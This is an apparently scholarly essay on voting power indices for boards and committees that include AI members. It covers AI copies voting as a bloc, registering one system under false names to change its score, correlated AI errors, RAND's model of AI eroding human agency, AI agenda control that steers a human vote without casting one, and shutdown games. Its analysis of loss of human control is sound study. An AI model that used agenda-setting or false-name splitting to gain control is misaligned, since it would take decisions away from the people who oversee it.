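Under the Shapley–Shubik index, each of the eight members has a score of 1/8 if ties fail. If the chair has a casting vote, the chair's score is 1/4, because the chair is pivotal in the fourth and fifth of the eight places. Each of the other members then has 3/28.

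### When SKAI's vote decides

SKAI has the same score as an ordinary director in every row of the table. But the effect of its vote on what the people want differs from row to row, and the score doesn't show this.

Suppose seven people attend and a tied vote fails. SKAI's vote matters only when four people are in favour and three against. If SKAI votes yes, the proposal passes with five votes, and if it votes no, the proposal fails on a tie. Without SKAI on the board, the four people would have been a majority. SKAI can therefore block a proposal that a bare majority of the people support, but it can't help pass one that most of them oppose.

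With six people attending, SKAI has the opposite effect. If they split three–three, the proposal would fail without SKAI but passes if SKAI votes yes. SKAI was therefore a tie-breaker in 2025 if all six others voted. It never took part in a meeting with more than six people that year, because the seventh director, elected on 20 December, missed the three remaining meetings.

Giving the chair a casting vote would create a third pattern. In all 30 of SKAI's swings, the people would split four–three with the chair among the three, and SKAI's vote would decide whether the chair's side wins. The chair is the prime minister, whose government elected SKAI and can dismiss it, so a casting vote would make SKAI's seat much more politically sensitive.

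These patterns also affect the legal risk. Suppose a court struck out SKAI's vote and recounted the rest. A proposal that passed with five of eight votes had at least four people behind it, which is a majority of seven, so it would still stand. A proposal that passed with four of seven might have had only three people behind it, and it would fall. The decisions of autumn 2025 are therefore more exposed to a recount than those taken by the full board of eight, as long as ties fail. (A court could of course annul a decision for a procedural fault without recounting anything.)

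There is no sign that any director controls SKAI's vote. But people operate the system, and a director who could settle how it voted would have two of the eight votes. That director would decide the result when three or four of the other six people were in favour, which happens in 35 of 64 combinations, or 55 percent. Each of the other people would drop from 27 to 23 percent. Giving the chair a casting vote would change the scores by the same amount.

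### Four scores for the same people

SKAI has only one vote, so the people easily outvote it when they agree. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Message from the Chairman of the Management Board* sets out a plan for AI to be involved in 70 percent of the fund's management decisions within two years. A board with more AI members might have five people and three copies of one AI system, each with one vote, and need five votes to pass a proposal. How much of the power would the people have as a group?

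One way to score the people as a group is to merge them into a single player with five votes. This player can pass any proposal alone, and the AI copies, with only three votes, can't pass anything without it. The merged player is therefore a dictator, and every index gives it 100 percent.

Another way is to add up the people's Shapley–Shubik indices. If the three copies can vote differently from one another, the board has eight players with identical roles. Each has an index of 1/8, so the five people have a total of 5/8, or 62.5 percent, which equals their share of the seats. The total would be the same if a proposal needed all eight votes, or only one.

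If the copies always vote alike, they form a bloc with three votes, so the board has six players. In a random ordering, the bloc is equally likely to have any number of people ahead of it from zero to five. It is pivotal if two, three or four people are ahead, because its three votes then take the total from below five to five or more. These are three of the six cases, so the bloc has an index of 1/2 and each of the five people has an index of 1/10.

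The last method counts how often the people's votes settle the result regardless of how the copies vote. Five people can vote in 32 ways.

| People voting yes | Combinations | Result if the copies all vote no | Result if the copies all vote yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| 1 | 5 | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | 10 | Fails | Passes |
| 3 | 10 | Fails | Passes |
| 4 | 5 | Fails | Passes |
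| 5 | 1 | Passes | Passes |

The copies can't change the result in the first two rows or the last, which contain 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 of the 32 combinations, or 22 percent. In the other 25, the copies could decide the result by voting together, so their Banzhaf measure as a bloc is 25/32.

The people's score is therefore 100, 62.5, 50 or 22 percent under the same voting rule. The scores answer different questions.

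| Score for the people | Value | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged into one player | 100% | Could the people always decide if they all voted together? |
| Summed Shapley–Shubik, separate copies | 62.5% | In a random ordering of eight members, how often is the pivotal one a person? |
| Summed Shapley–Shubik, copies as a bloc | 50% | How often is the pivotal player a person if the copies count as one player? |
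| Settled by the people's votes | 22% | If the people vote by coin toss, how often can the copies make no difference? |

The first and last scores both measure enforcement and differ only in whether the people coordinate. People who can agree on a position and stick to it have complete control of this board, but if they vote separately on the merits, the copies will often decide the outcome. A company that advertised the 100 percent score would be right about its rules but misleading if the people on its board never agreed on anything.

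The 22 percent counts both approvals and rejections, and six of the seven settled combinations are rejections. Any four people can block a proposal, but all five must agree to pass one against the copies' wishes. I would report those two numbers, four and five, next to any percentage, because they don't depend on treating votes as coin tosses.

The same methods give less dramatic results for Samruk-Kazyna. With seven people and SKAI voting, and ties failing, the people again score 100 percent when merged into one voter, and their separate Shapley–Shubik indices add up to 87.5 percent. The people's votes settle the result in 93 of 128 combinations, or 73 percent, and SKAI's vote decides the other 35. In autumn 2025, when the board had six people and SKAI, the people's votes settled 44 of 64 combinations, or 69 percent.

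### What people gain by forming a bloc

When the copies vote as a bloc, each person's Banzhaf measure also falls, even though the number of seats and votes stays the same. A person on the imaginary board has a swing when the others cast exactly four yes votes. With eight separate players, this happens in 35 of 128 combinations (27 percent), as on the Samruk-Kazyna board. With the copies voting as a bloc, it happens in only five of 32 (16 percent): four in which the bloc and exactly one of the other four people vote yes, and one in which all four other people vote yes and the bloc votes no.

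The people can also form a bloc, as Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg could have done in the Council of 1958. Suppose the five people first vote privately, then all vote on the board the way their majority decided. A person's private vote is decisive if the other four split two–two, which happens in 6 of 16 combinations. The people's bloc always decides the board's vote, so each person's measure is 6/16 × 1, or 37.5 percent. This is more than twice the 16 percent that each has when the people vote separately against a bloc of copies.

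After a three–two private vote, voting as a bloc requires two people to vote on the board for something they oppose. This may be unlawful on a company board if directors have a duty to use their own judgment. If the board votes by secret ballot, the group can't identify a person who votes against its decision. The 100 percent score applies only if the people have solved these problems.

### Splitting one player into several

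If a rule capped the power of AI systems, or paid their owners according to an index, an owner might try to change the score by registering one system under several names. Computer scientists call this *false-name manipulation*. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) studies a player that splits its votes among two or more identities, and compares their combined index with the player's index before the split.

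A player that splits its votes between two identities can raise or lower its combined Shapley–Shubik index. If three players must all approve, each has an index of 1/3. When one of them splits, four players must all approve, so the two identities together have 1/2. If any of three players can trigger an action alone, each again has 1/3. When one of them splits its votes in half, neither identity can trigger the action alone, and one of them is pivotal only if the two come first and second in the ordering. That happens in 4 of 24 orderings, so together they have 1/6.

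Splitting a player into two identities can't more than double its Shapley–Shubik index. If one identity is pivotal, the undivided player would also have been pivotal on joining the same other players. The identity is no more likely than the undivided player to join after exactly those players, so its index can't exceed the original, and the two together can't exceed twice the original. In a game with n players, the exact limits on the combined index are 2n/(n + 1) and 2/(n + 1) times the original. With n = 3 these factors are 3/2 and 1/2, and the two examples reach them.

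Aziz and colleagues proved that finding out whether a helpful split exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large game. This does little to protect a committee of eight, because anyone with a laptop can try every split.

The Banzhaf measure is less sensitive to a split in two. As the game theorist Ehud Lehrer noted in 1988, two players who merge into a bloc have exactly the sum of their separate measures. To see why, fix the votes of all the other players and let S be the coalition of those who vote yes. With v(S) = 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one, the chances that i and j can each change the result are

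for i: ½[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + ½[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})]

for j: ½[v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] + ½[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i})]

The factors of one half appear because the other member of the pair is equally likely to vote yes or no. When we add the two lines, the terms with only i or only j cancel, leaving v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S), which is 1 exactly when the bloc has a swing. So a director who controlled SKAI's vote would have a measure of 70/128, twice the 35/128 of a single member.

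The equality fails for three or more players. The three copies each have a Banzhaf measure of 35/128 when they vote separately, or 105/128 in total, but only 100/128 as a bloc. Their combined Shapley–Shubik index rises from 37.5 to 50 percent, so by that index the copies gain from voting together, while by the Banzhaf measure they lose. For separate copies, the Banzhaf total is only the average number of them that could change the result alone, so the fall in each person's measure is better evidence of how the bloc affects people.

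False names can change a player's score without changing what anyone can force. Under the rule requiring everybody's approval, the player who splits raises its index from 1/3 to 1/2 only by adding a name, since it could already veto the decision. In the second example, the player loses half its index but can trigger the action as easily as before, because it controls both identities. An accurate calculation would start by merging all the votes that one operator controls, whatever names they appear under.

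### Groups that form before the vote

Merging is too blunt for allies who usually act together but keep separate interests. In 1977 Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley–Shubik index to games with *prior unions*, which are groups that form before the coalition does. Owen counts only the orderings in which the members of each union arrive one directly after another, and then asks as usual which player is pivotal. A union's total is the same as the index it would have as a single player, but each member keeps a score of its own. (Owen later published a version for the Banzhaf measure.)

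For the board of five people and three copies, the result depends on who has formed a union.

| Prior unions | Each person | Each copy | People in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/8 | 1/8 | 62.5% |
| The copies | 1/10 | 1/6 | 50% |
| The people | 1/5 | 0 | 100% |
| The people and the copies | 1/5 | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, the union of copies is pivotal in half of the permitted orderings, and each of its three members is pivotal in a third of those. In the last two rows, all five people arrive together. At most three copies can arrive before them, too few to pass a proposal, so a person always completes the majority.

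Three of the four group scores therefore come from one formula, with different assumptions about who cooperates. This makes their differences easier to discuss, because a board can ask whether its human members really form a union instead of arguing about percentages. Owen's index is less helpful for understanding the 22 percent, which concerns whether the copies could overrule the people if the people vote independently.

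Someone still has to specify the unions before an index with prior unions can be calculated. The evidence for a union of people might be a signed agreement or a record of common positions, but for AI systems it has to come from measuring how often they give the same answers.

### How alike AI systems are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Shared errors are better evidence than overall agreement that two models reach their answers in similar ways, because good models agree on most questions simply by being right. On one leaderboard, the models chose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both were wrong. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers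 to a four-option question would agree 33 percent of the time.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy. It found, too, that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

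These results come from questions with known answers, and most board votes aren't like that, so they don't supply a correlation that can go straight into an index. But they make it a poor starting assumption that AI members err independently. When three AI members each make a bad decision 10 percent of the time, a majority of them will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always err together.

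A simple model shows how much partial agreement would matter on the imaginary board. Suppose that with probability c the three copies all follow a single coin toss, and that otherwise each tosses its own coin. Any two copies then agree with probability (1 + c)/2. A person's chance of casting the deciding vote is an average of the two earlier results, 35/128 for separate copies and 20/128 for a bloc:

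(35 − 15c) / 128.

The board does what most of its human members want 201/256 of the time when the AI copies vote separately and 156/256 of the time when they vote as a bloc.

| How often two copies agree | Person's chance of casting the deciding vote | Human majority gets its way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (independent) | 27% | 79% |
| 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 100% (a bloc) | 16% | 61% |

Even if the copies decided everything, the human majority would still get its way half the time by chance. The drop from 79 to 61 percent in the last column therefore cuts the people's advantage over chance from 29 percentage points to 11.

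The table assumes that the copies' votes are unrelated to the people's. If the copies tend to agree with the human majority, their agreement with one another does less harm. Such a tendency is quite possible if they were trained on the same board's past decisions, as SKAI was. It would be worth checking this on the board's own past proposals. A company could give these to each AI member without the outcomes and record how often the AI members agree with one another when the people were divided, because those are the votes on which their seats matter. Buying the three systems from three different companies would probably help, but the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that it would not be enough to make them three independent players.

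## Counting people in the winning coalitions: RAND's model

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, count the people in the combinations of people and AI systems that can carry a decision. A single percentage for the people on a board doesn't show which combinations those are. RAND, the US research organization that published Coleman's 1968 paper, also published this report. Moon and Boudreaux want to track whether people can still shape collective outcomes as AI systems take on more decisions in government and the economy, and to identify the point after which the loss of that ability might be irreversible.

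They worry about slow change. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the work, Boudreaux says that each decision to delegate something to an AI system may make perfect sense, but millions of such decisions could leave no human really deciding anything.

### Decisive coalitions

The model uses social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. A coalition is *decisive* for option x over option y if the group ranks x above y whenever all the coalition's members do, regardless of what everyone else prefers. If people vote between two options according to their preferences, the decisive coalitions are the winning coalitions of a simple game. A coalition can be decisive in only one direction, as in the old Council, where France and Belgium together could reject a proposal but not pass one.

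A winning coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member would make it lose. Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: the distribution of decisive coalitions, and the size and composition of the minimal ones. In a simple game, a natural way to describe the distribution is to count the minimal winning coalitions and how often each player appears in them. Size is the number of members, and composition is how many of them are people.

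RAND's measures and the power indices summarize the same information in different ways, because the minimal winning coalitions determine the whole game and therefore every index.

### Adding AI voters to a committee

Suppose a committee of three people, P, Q and R, decides by majority. The minimal winning coalitions are {P, Q}, {P, R} and {Q, R}. The committee then admits two AI voters and requires three votes out of five. Any three members now form a minimal winning coalition, so there are ten. One consists of the three people, six have two people and one AI voter, and three have one person and both AI voters.

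| | Three people | Three people and two AI voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal winning coalitions | 3 | 10 |
| Minimal coalitions that include a given player | 2 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Members in each | 2 | 3 |
| Minimal coalitions with only people | 3 of 3 | 1 of 10 |
| People's share of all places in minimal coalitions | 100% | 60% |
| People's summed Shapley–Shubik indices | 1 | 3/5 |

The last two rows match only because all five members have the same role. In the payment system that requires H and at least one of two agents, A and B, the minimal coalitions are {H, A} and {H, B}. H fills two of the four places in these coalitions, or 50 percent, but has a Shapley–Shubik index of 2/3.

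Composition becomes more informative as the committee admits further AI voters, one at a time, and keeps deciding by majority.

| AI voters | Votes needed | Minimal winning coalitions | Only people | Only AI voters | People's summed Shapley–Shubik indices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
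| 4 | 4 | 35 | 0 | 1 | 43% |

With one AI voter, the people have to be unanimous to pass anything without its help. With three, the people can't pass anything by themselves, but they can still block. With four, the AI voters can pass anything, and the people can't stop them. The summed index falls smoothly throughout. Moon and Boudreaux say their measures can detect nonlinear acceleration in the loss of agency, and here composition does show the abrupt changes.

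### Removing people

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI reduces human agency. The growing committee is an example of one, *AI enfranchisement*, in which AI systems become members of the groups that decide. Another is *human disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people have decision-making roles.

When a company replaces a five-person committee that decides by majority with a single manager, the ten minimal winning coalitions of three people become one coalition of one person. Before and after the change, the coalitions consist entirely of humans and the people's Shapley–Shubik indices sum to 1. Only the number and size of the coalitions show that four fewer people have a say.

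The loss is harder to find when the committee still exists but handles fewer decisions. Suppose three people used to vote on 100 payments a month, and an AI agent now approves 80 of them alone. None of the committee's scores change. To find the loss, an analyst has to list the types of payment and then find the minimal coalitions for each type, which shows that the agent is the only minimal coalition for 80 of the payments.

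Boudreaux suggests watching the range of tasks an AI system may decide, how often people override its recommendations, and how much time they have to do so. The last two depend on behavior as well as rules. Coleman warned in 1968 that the power a rule gives someone helps predict what they will do but is not enough on its own.

People may also choose to shrink the electorate themselves. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026) examines how a voting rule gives members preferences about who else should vote, since a different electorate would make different decisions. It proves that some populations are unstable in this respect under every reasonable rule. The result isn't specific to AI, but it weakens the assumption that a group with a vote will protect every member's place in it.

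### When one coalition is left

RAND's model has a *terminal state*, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In a simple game, every member of that coalition has a veto and everyone else is a null player. Social choice theorists call such a coalition an oligarchy. If it has only one member, that member is a dictator, as *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) notes.

This condition concerns how concentrated power is, and people could lose control even if it is not met. Five AI voters who decide by majority have ten minimal coalitions, none of which includes a person, so they are far from the terminal state unless they form a bloc. Three people who decide everything unanimously are in the terminal state with no AI involved. The number of coalitions can also mislead as a warning sign. It rose from three to 35 while the three people on the growing committee lost control,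 so it needs to be read alongside who is in the coalitions.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the loss. The AI systems in charge would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many procedures would be costly and complex. Only the first reason follows from the coalitions themselves. This is presumably why Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations also test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

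Gafni (2025) provides some formal support for the link between concentration and permanence. It studies voting rules that a group can vote to replace, and calls a rule *self-maintaining* if no other rule can replace it in such a vote. When members' preferences are independent and unbiased, and ties may break either way, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining, so an oligarchy of several members could still vote itself out of power.

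### Requiring people in every coalition

For high-stakes areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest considering a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. The committee of three people and two AI voters already has at least one person in every winning coalition. If its voting rule required two, the three coalitions of one person and both AI voters would no longer win, leaving seven minimal winning coalitions. Any two people could then block a proposal, even one that both AI voters supported, which now takes all three people to block. The people's summed Shapley–Shubik index would rise from 60 to 80 percent.

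A percentage based on composition is less reliable. If the two AI voters form a bloc, there are now four minimal winning coalitions: the three people together, and the bloc with any one of them.

| | Separate AI voters | AI voters as a bloc |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal coalitions with only people | 10% | 25% |
| People's share of places | 60% | 67% |
| People's summed Shapley–Shubik indices | 60% | 50% |
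| Each person's Banzhaf measure | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Both composition figures rise, although each person's vote now matters less often. Giving the bloc two places instead of one would lower the people's share of places to 50 percent but would not change the 25 percent.

Unequal votes cause another problem. A player's share of the places in minimal coalitions is itself a power index, which the economist Manfred Holler proposed in 1982, and its well-known defect is that it can give a player with fewer votes a higher score. Under the rule [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the player with 20 votes appears in two minimal coalitions and each player with 15 appears in three. If a person with 20 votes traded places with an AI system that had 15, the person's share would rise, even though their swings would fall from five to three out of 16. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices never give a player with fewer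 votes a higher score.

The composition of winning coalitions is most useful for establishing yes-or-no facts, such as whether any winning coalition consists only of people or only of AI systems. The indices are safer for comparing degrees of power.

### Choosing what people vote on

The third route is *AI agenda control*, in which an AI system shapes the options that reach the people who decide. Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people may never know about the options the system left out. (Persuasion is different, since it can work even when people see every option. In the trial that Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes, professional analysts went with the option their AI agent was randomly assigned to favor 86 percent of the time.)

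Suppose three people, P, Q and R, have to choose one of three suppliers, x, y and z. An AI system picks two for the ballot, and the people decide between them by majority vote.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | x | y | z |
| Q | y | z | x |
| R | z | x | y |

Different majorities can prefer supplier x to y, y to z, and z to x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that in such a circle, a classic problem in social choice, no option is a *Condorcet winner*, one that beats or ties with every other option in pairwise majority votes. An AI system that knows these preferences and chooses which two suppliers go to a vote can get any supplier it wants. It gets x by offering x and y, y by offering y and z, and z by offering z and x. Without a circle, it has less control. For example, if majorities prefer x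 to both y and z, and prefer y to z, it can get x or y but never z.

On any given ballot, any two of the three people can still win, every minimal winning coalition consists only of people, and the people's indices add up to 1. These indices omit the AI system's role in choosing the options because social choice models usually take the options as given, as the textbook chapter *Aggregation* does. To include that role, the model would have to add every option that could have reached the ballot and a move in which the AI system selects two of them.

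When the target is "the company hires x", two people can elect x only if x is on the ballot. The AI system can put x on the ballot but can't vote. So the minimal winning coalitions are the AI system with any two people, and none consists only of people.

| Model | Minimal coalitions for x | Only people | People's summed Shapley–Shubik indices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote on a ballot that includes x | Any two people | 3 of 3 | 1 |
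| AI system's choice of ballot included | AI system and any two people | 0 of 3 | 1/2 |

The AI system is now a veto player, because it can keep x from being hired by leaving x off the ballot, even if all three people want x. Its own index is 1/2. Both the indices and the composition measures therefore reflect agenda control once the model includes the right move, but neither can show that the move is missing from a model.

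This calculation also suggests letting any two people add an option to the ballot. They could then force the choice of x whatever the AI system offers, which would make the AI system a null player. But people can't add a supplier nobody has heard of, so the company would also need a way to find options that doesn't depend on the same system.

Researchers in computational social choice have long studied a related problem called *control*. *Control for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (2025) describes the usual version, in which an election's organizer adds or removes candidates to help a favorite, and extends it to blocs of parties. Some cases are easy to compute and others are NP-hard.

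A right to refuse what the AI system proposes could be another safeguard. In the model of *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), a mediator suggests compromises and participants vote on each against the status quo. In the simplest version, they accept a proposal if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. Voting protects participants from a change they dislike only if a majority also dislikes it.

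Yet *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, by Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, shows that a proposer without a vote can have dictatorial power over a majority that is free to refuse. In each of several rounds, the proposer offers an alternative to the current default, and the default after the final vote takes effect. Everyone knows everyone's preferences, and neither the voters nor the proposer can commit to future decisions. The result requires preferences to be *manipulable*, meaning that for every option except the proposer's favorite, there is another that both the proposer and a majority prefer to it.

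The three suppliers meet this condition if the AI system likes z best and y least. Suppose the company currently uses y and there are two rounds. In the second round, if y is still the default, the AI system will propose x, and P and R will vote for it. If x is the default, the AI system will propose z, and Q and R will vote for it. So when the AI system proposes x in the first round, passing x leads to z and rejecting it leads to x. Q and R prefer z to x, so they vote yes, and the company ends up with z.

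P and Q both preferred y, the supplier they already had, and could have kept it by voting no in both rounds. So on any measure of what coalitions can force, they had the power to prevent this result. But P would have gained by switching to x in the second round, and Q, expecting that, had good reason to vote yes in the first. Because P and Q had no binding agreement, the AI system got its favorite supplier without casting a vote.

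## Decisions with more than two outcomes

The score for the AI system that picked suppliers for the ballot treated a choice among three suppliers as a yes-or-no question about whether the company hires x. For many decisions, one such question is not enough.

Suppose two people, P and Q, and an AI system, A, run a machine that can continue, pause or shut down. Each person presses a button for one of these three outcomes, and at the same moment the AI system chooses "continue" or "pause". If both people press "shut down", the machine shuts down. Otherwise it pauses if either person presses "pause" or "shut down". If both press "continue", the AI system's choice takes effect.

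Two correct analyses of the same machine can give different power indices, depending on whether they count pausing as a way of stopping it. If pausing counts, each of the two people and the AI system can stop the machine alone, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. Shutting the machine down takes both people, so the AI system is a null player in an analysis of shutdown alone.

### What each coalition can force

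P can guarantee a pause by pressing "pause", whatever Q and the AI system do. Pressing "shut down" leaves a pause or a shutdown possible, and pressing "continue" leaves continuing or a pause possible. P can therefore force exactly the sets of outcomes that include a pause, and the same is true of Q.

The only outcome the AI system can rule out is continuing. If it chooses "pause", the machine will pause or shut down, depending on what the people choose. If it chooses "continue", all three outcomes remain possible.

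P and the AI system together can force no more than P can alone. Q can always cause a pause, so every set of outcomes they can force must contain "pause", and P alone can already force all of those sets. P and Q together can force a shutdown or a pause, but they can't force the machine to continue, because the AI system may choose "pause". All three together can force any outcome.

This gives the whole effectivity function. With three outcomes, there are six targets X besides the empty set and the full set, and each has its own simple game v_X.

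| Target X | Minimal winning coalitions | Shapley–Shubik index, each person | Shapley–Shubik index, AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | P, Q and A together | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Pause or shut down | P; Q; A | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Pause | P; Q | 1/2 | 0 |
| Continue or shut down | P and Q together | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shut down | P and Q together | 1/2 | 0 |
| Continue or pause | P; Q | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unweighted average | | 4/9 | 1/9 |

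No row needs a count of orderings. In each one, the players who matter have interchangeable roles, so they divide the index equally.

The rows for X and "not X" also have equal scores. This machine is a determined game even though everybody acts at once, so the two games are duals. The six targets therefore amount to three questions: does the machine continue, does it pause, and does it shut down?

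Equal weights on the three questions give 4/9 for each person and 1/9 for the AI system. If "does it continue?" has weight w, the AI system scores w/3 and each person gets half of the rest. The AI system's score therefore ranges from zero, when that question has no weight, to 1/3, the same as each person's, when it has all the weight. 1/3 may be the right figure for a company that mainly worries about needless interruptions, while a company worried about losing the ability to shut the system down would want zero.

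With equal weights, the average depends on how finely the outcomes are divided, so the weights are less neutral than they look. Suppose the machine can continue at full or half speed, and the AI system also picks the speed when neither person intervenes. There are now four outcomes and 14 targets. The AI system has an index of 1/3 for six targets and zero for the other eight, so its average rises from 1/9 to 1/7. If nobody cares about the speed, the rise comes only from how the outcomes were listed. The AI system's score on this machine stays between 0 and 1/3 whatever the weights, and reporting that range avoids having to defend a particular average.

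A person has the same index for "pause", which takes one button, and for "shut down", which takes two, but their score on Coleman's power to initiate differs between the two.

| Outcome to force | Power to initiate, each person | Power to initiate, AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Pause | 1 | 0 |
| Shut down | 1/3 | 0 |

### Indices for a whole effectivity function

Karos and Peters use axioms to develop a class of power indices for effectivity functions, with either finite or infinite sets of outcomes. They want a power score to depend on the issue being decided, which an index for a single simple game can't do. They also apply the approach to spatial political games, where players and policies have positions in a space.

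One of their examples is the US legislative system. An ordinary bill can't become law without the House of Representatives, so the House is a veto player on bills. But the president and two thirds of the senators present can approve a treaty without the House, so it is a null player on treaties. A single number for the House's power has to combine these two roles, so it depends on how much weight each kind of decision gets.

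The four axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley–Shubik index for simple games carry over to a weighted average like the one for the machine. To state the transfer axiom, we combine the tables of two effectivity functions entry by entry with "or" and "and". If every column is a simple game, the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies the axiom in each column, so a weighted average of the columns satisfies it too.

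This argument works for every fixed set of weights, so these four axioms can't determine what the weights should be. Choosing them requires either a further axiom or a judgment about the issues. Kong and Peters (2023), in *Power indices for networks, with applications to matching markets*, add network neutrality, an axiom specific to their setting, to transfer, symmetry and a dummy property. Their effectivity functions describe which links agents can form or cut, as when workers and firms choose each other. A committee deciding whether to shut down a machine has no comparable structure, so it would have to say openly which outcomes it considers important.

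### When a third candidate changes the balance

Groups with equal power over a choice between two outcomes may have unequal power when there is a third. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) considers a hiring committee of three groups, with six, five and three members, each of which votes as a bloc. With two candidates, any two groups together have a majority, so all three have equal power on every established index. With three or more candidates, their power depends on the voting rule, and the traditional indices can be highly misleading, according to the paper.

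*The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2021) extends the Banzhaf measure to decisions with three options and compares how often a player is pivotal with how often a dictator would be. The calculation is short for *plurality* voting, where each group votes for one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. Suppose three groups have six, five and three votes, there are m candidates, and each group has a random favourite. The largest group gets its way unless the other two agree on someone else, because their combined eight votes beat its six. A smaller group matters only when the other two disagree, and then it can only choose between their candidates.

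If one group's favourite is drawn again at random, the winner changes with some probability. Dividing this by the same probability for a dictator gives 1 − 1/m for the group of six and 2(m − 1)/m² for each of the others.

| Candidates | Group of six | Group of five | Group of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 44% |
| 10 | 90% | 18% | 18% |

As the number of candidates grows, the largest group comes closer to being a dictator. *Influence in Weighted Committees* notes that this result assumes sincere votes and independent preferences.

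The effectivity function captures none of this. However many candidates there are, any two groups can elect anyone they like, and no group can rule anyone out alone. Each group has an index of 1/3 for every target, and therefore for every weighted average across targets. The largest group's advantage comes entirely from the other two failing to agree on a candidate. If an AI system cast the six votes and people cast the other eight, the people could still enforce any choice they agreed on, but with ten candidates and no agreement they would seldom be able to affect the result.

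*Borda's rule* also changes what the groups can force. With three candidates, every member gives two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third. The groups of five and three can give candidate x at most 16 points. But the rival that the group of five ranks second gets at least five points from these two groups, and the group of six can add 12, bringing it to 17. So the groups of five and three can't force the election of x, while the group of six can force it with either of the other groups.

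For the target "x wins", the structure is the same as in the payment system, with the group of six in H's place, so the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For the target "x doesn't win", any two groups are enough, so each has an index of 1/3. The unweighted average over the two targets is 1/2 for the group of six and 1/4 for each of the others.

As in the machine with matching buttons, the largest group has a veto but can't guarantee that x loses. If the group ranks the candidates y, z, x, the other groups can rank them x, z, y, and x wins with 16 points to 14 for z and 12 for y.

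### The outcomes on a player's menu

Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, measure influence without asking what a coalition can force against all opposition. They fix what everyone else reports and look at which outcomes one agent could still bring about. In their setting, each agent i reports a preference ranking R_i, and a rule φ turns the reports into an outcome. Agent i's *menu* is

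M_i(R_−i) = {φ(R_i, R_−i) : R_i is a ranking that i could report},

where R_−i stands for the other agents' reports. A dictator's menu always contains every outcome, and everybody else's contains only one.

In the machine example, with buttons in place of rankings, P's menu depends on what the other two do.

| Q presses | AI system chooses | P's menu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Continue | Continue, pause |
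| Continue | Pause | Pause |
| Pause | Either | Pause |
| Shut down | Either | Pause, shut down |

"Pause" is on every menu because P can force it, while "shut down" is there only when Q is already trying to shut the machine down. When Q pauses the machine, "pause" is the only item on P's menu, so P gets no credit for also being able to pause it. Counting swings has the same weakness as a way to measure a safeguard.

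The AI system has a choice only when both people press "continue". If each person is equally likely to press any of the three buttons and the AI system is equally likely to choose either option, the AI system has a choice 11 percent of the time and P has one 50 percent of the time. If each person instead presses "continue" 90 percent of the time and each of the other buttons 5 percent of the time, the AI system has a choice 81 percent of the time and P still has one 50 percent of the time. The people are leaving more decisions to the AI system, but nobody has gained or lost the ability to force anything.

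With only two outcomes, yes and no, a menu has two items if the agent's vote decides the result and one if it doesn't. The average size of the menu is therefore

1 + the probability that the agent's vote decides.

Both classic indices follow from this, under different assumptions about how the others vote. In the payment system, H's menu has an average size of 7/4 if the agents vote by independent coin tosses, and subtracting 1 gives H's Banzhaf measure, 3/4. If the agents instead share Straffin's unknown probability of voting yes, the average is 5/3, and subtracting 1 gives H's Shapley–Shubik index, 2/3.

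Basteck and Lojkine also show that if an agent's ranking is random and independent of the others', the average size of its menu equals the number of outcomes times the probability that the agent gets its favourite. H's vote agrees with the result in seven cases out of eight, so its average menu size is 2 × 7/8 = 7/4, as before. Subtracting 1 from this average is the correction for luck that Felsenthal and Machover made, so the menu result extends their idea to decisions with more than two outcomes.

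### Why honest reports matter

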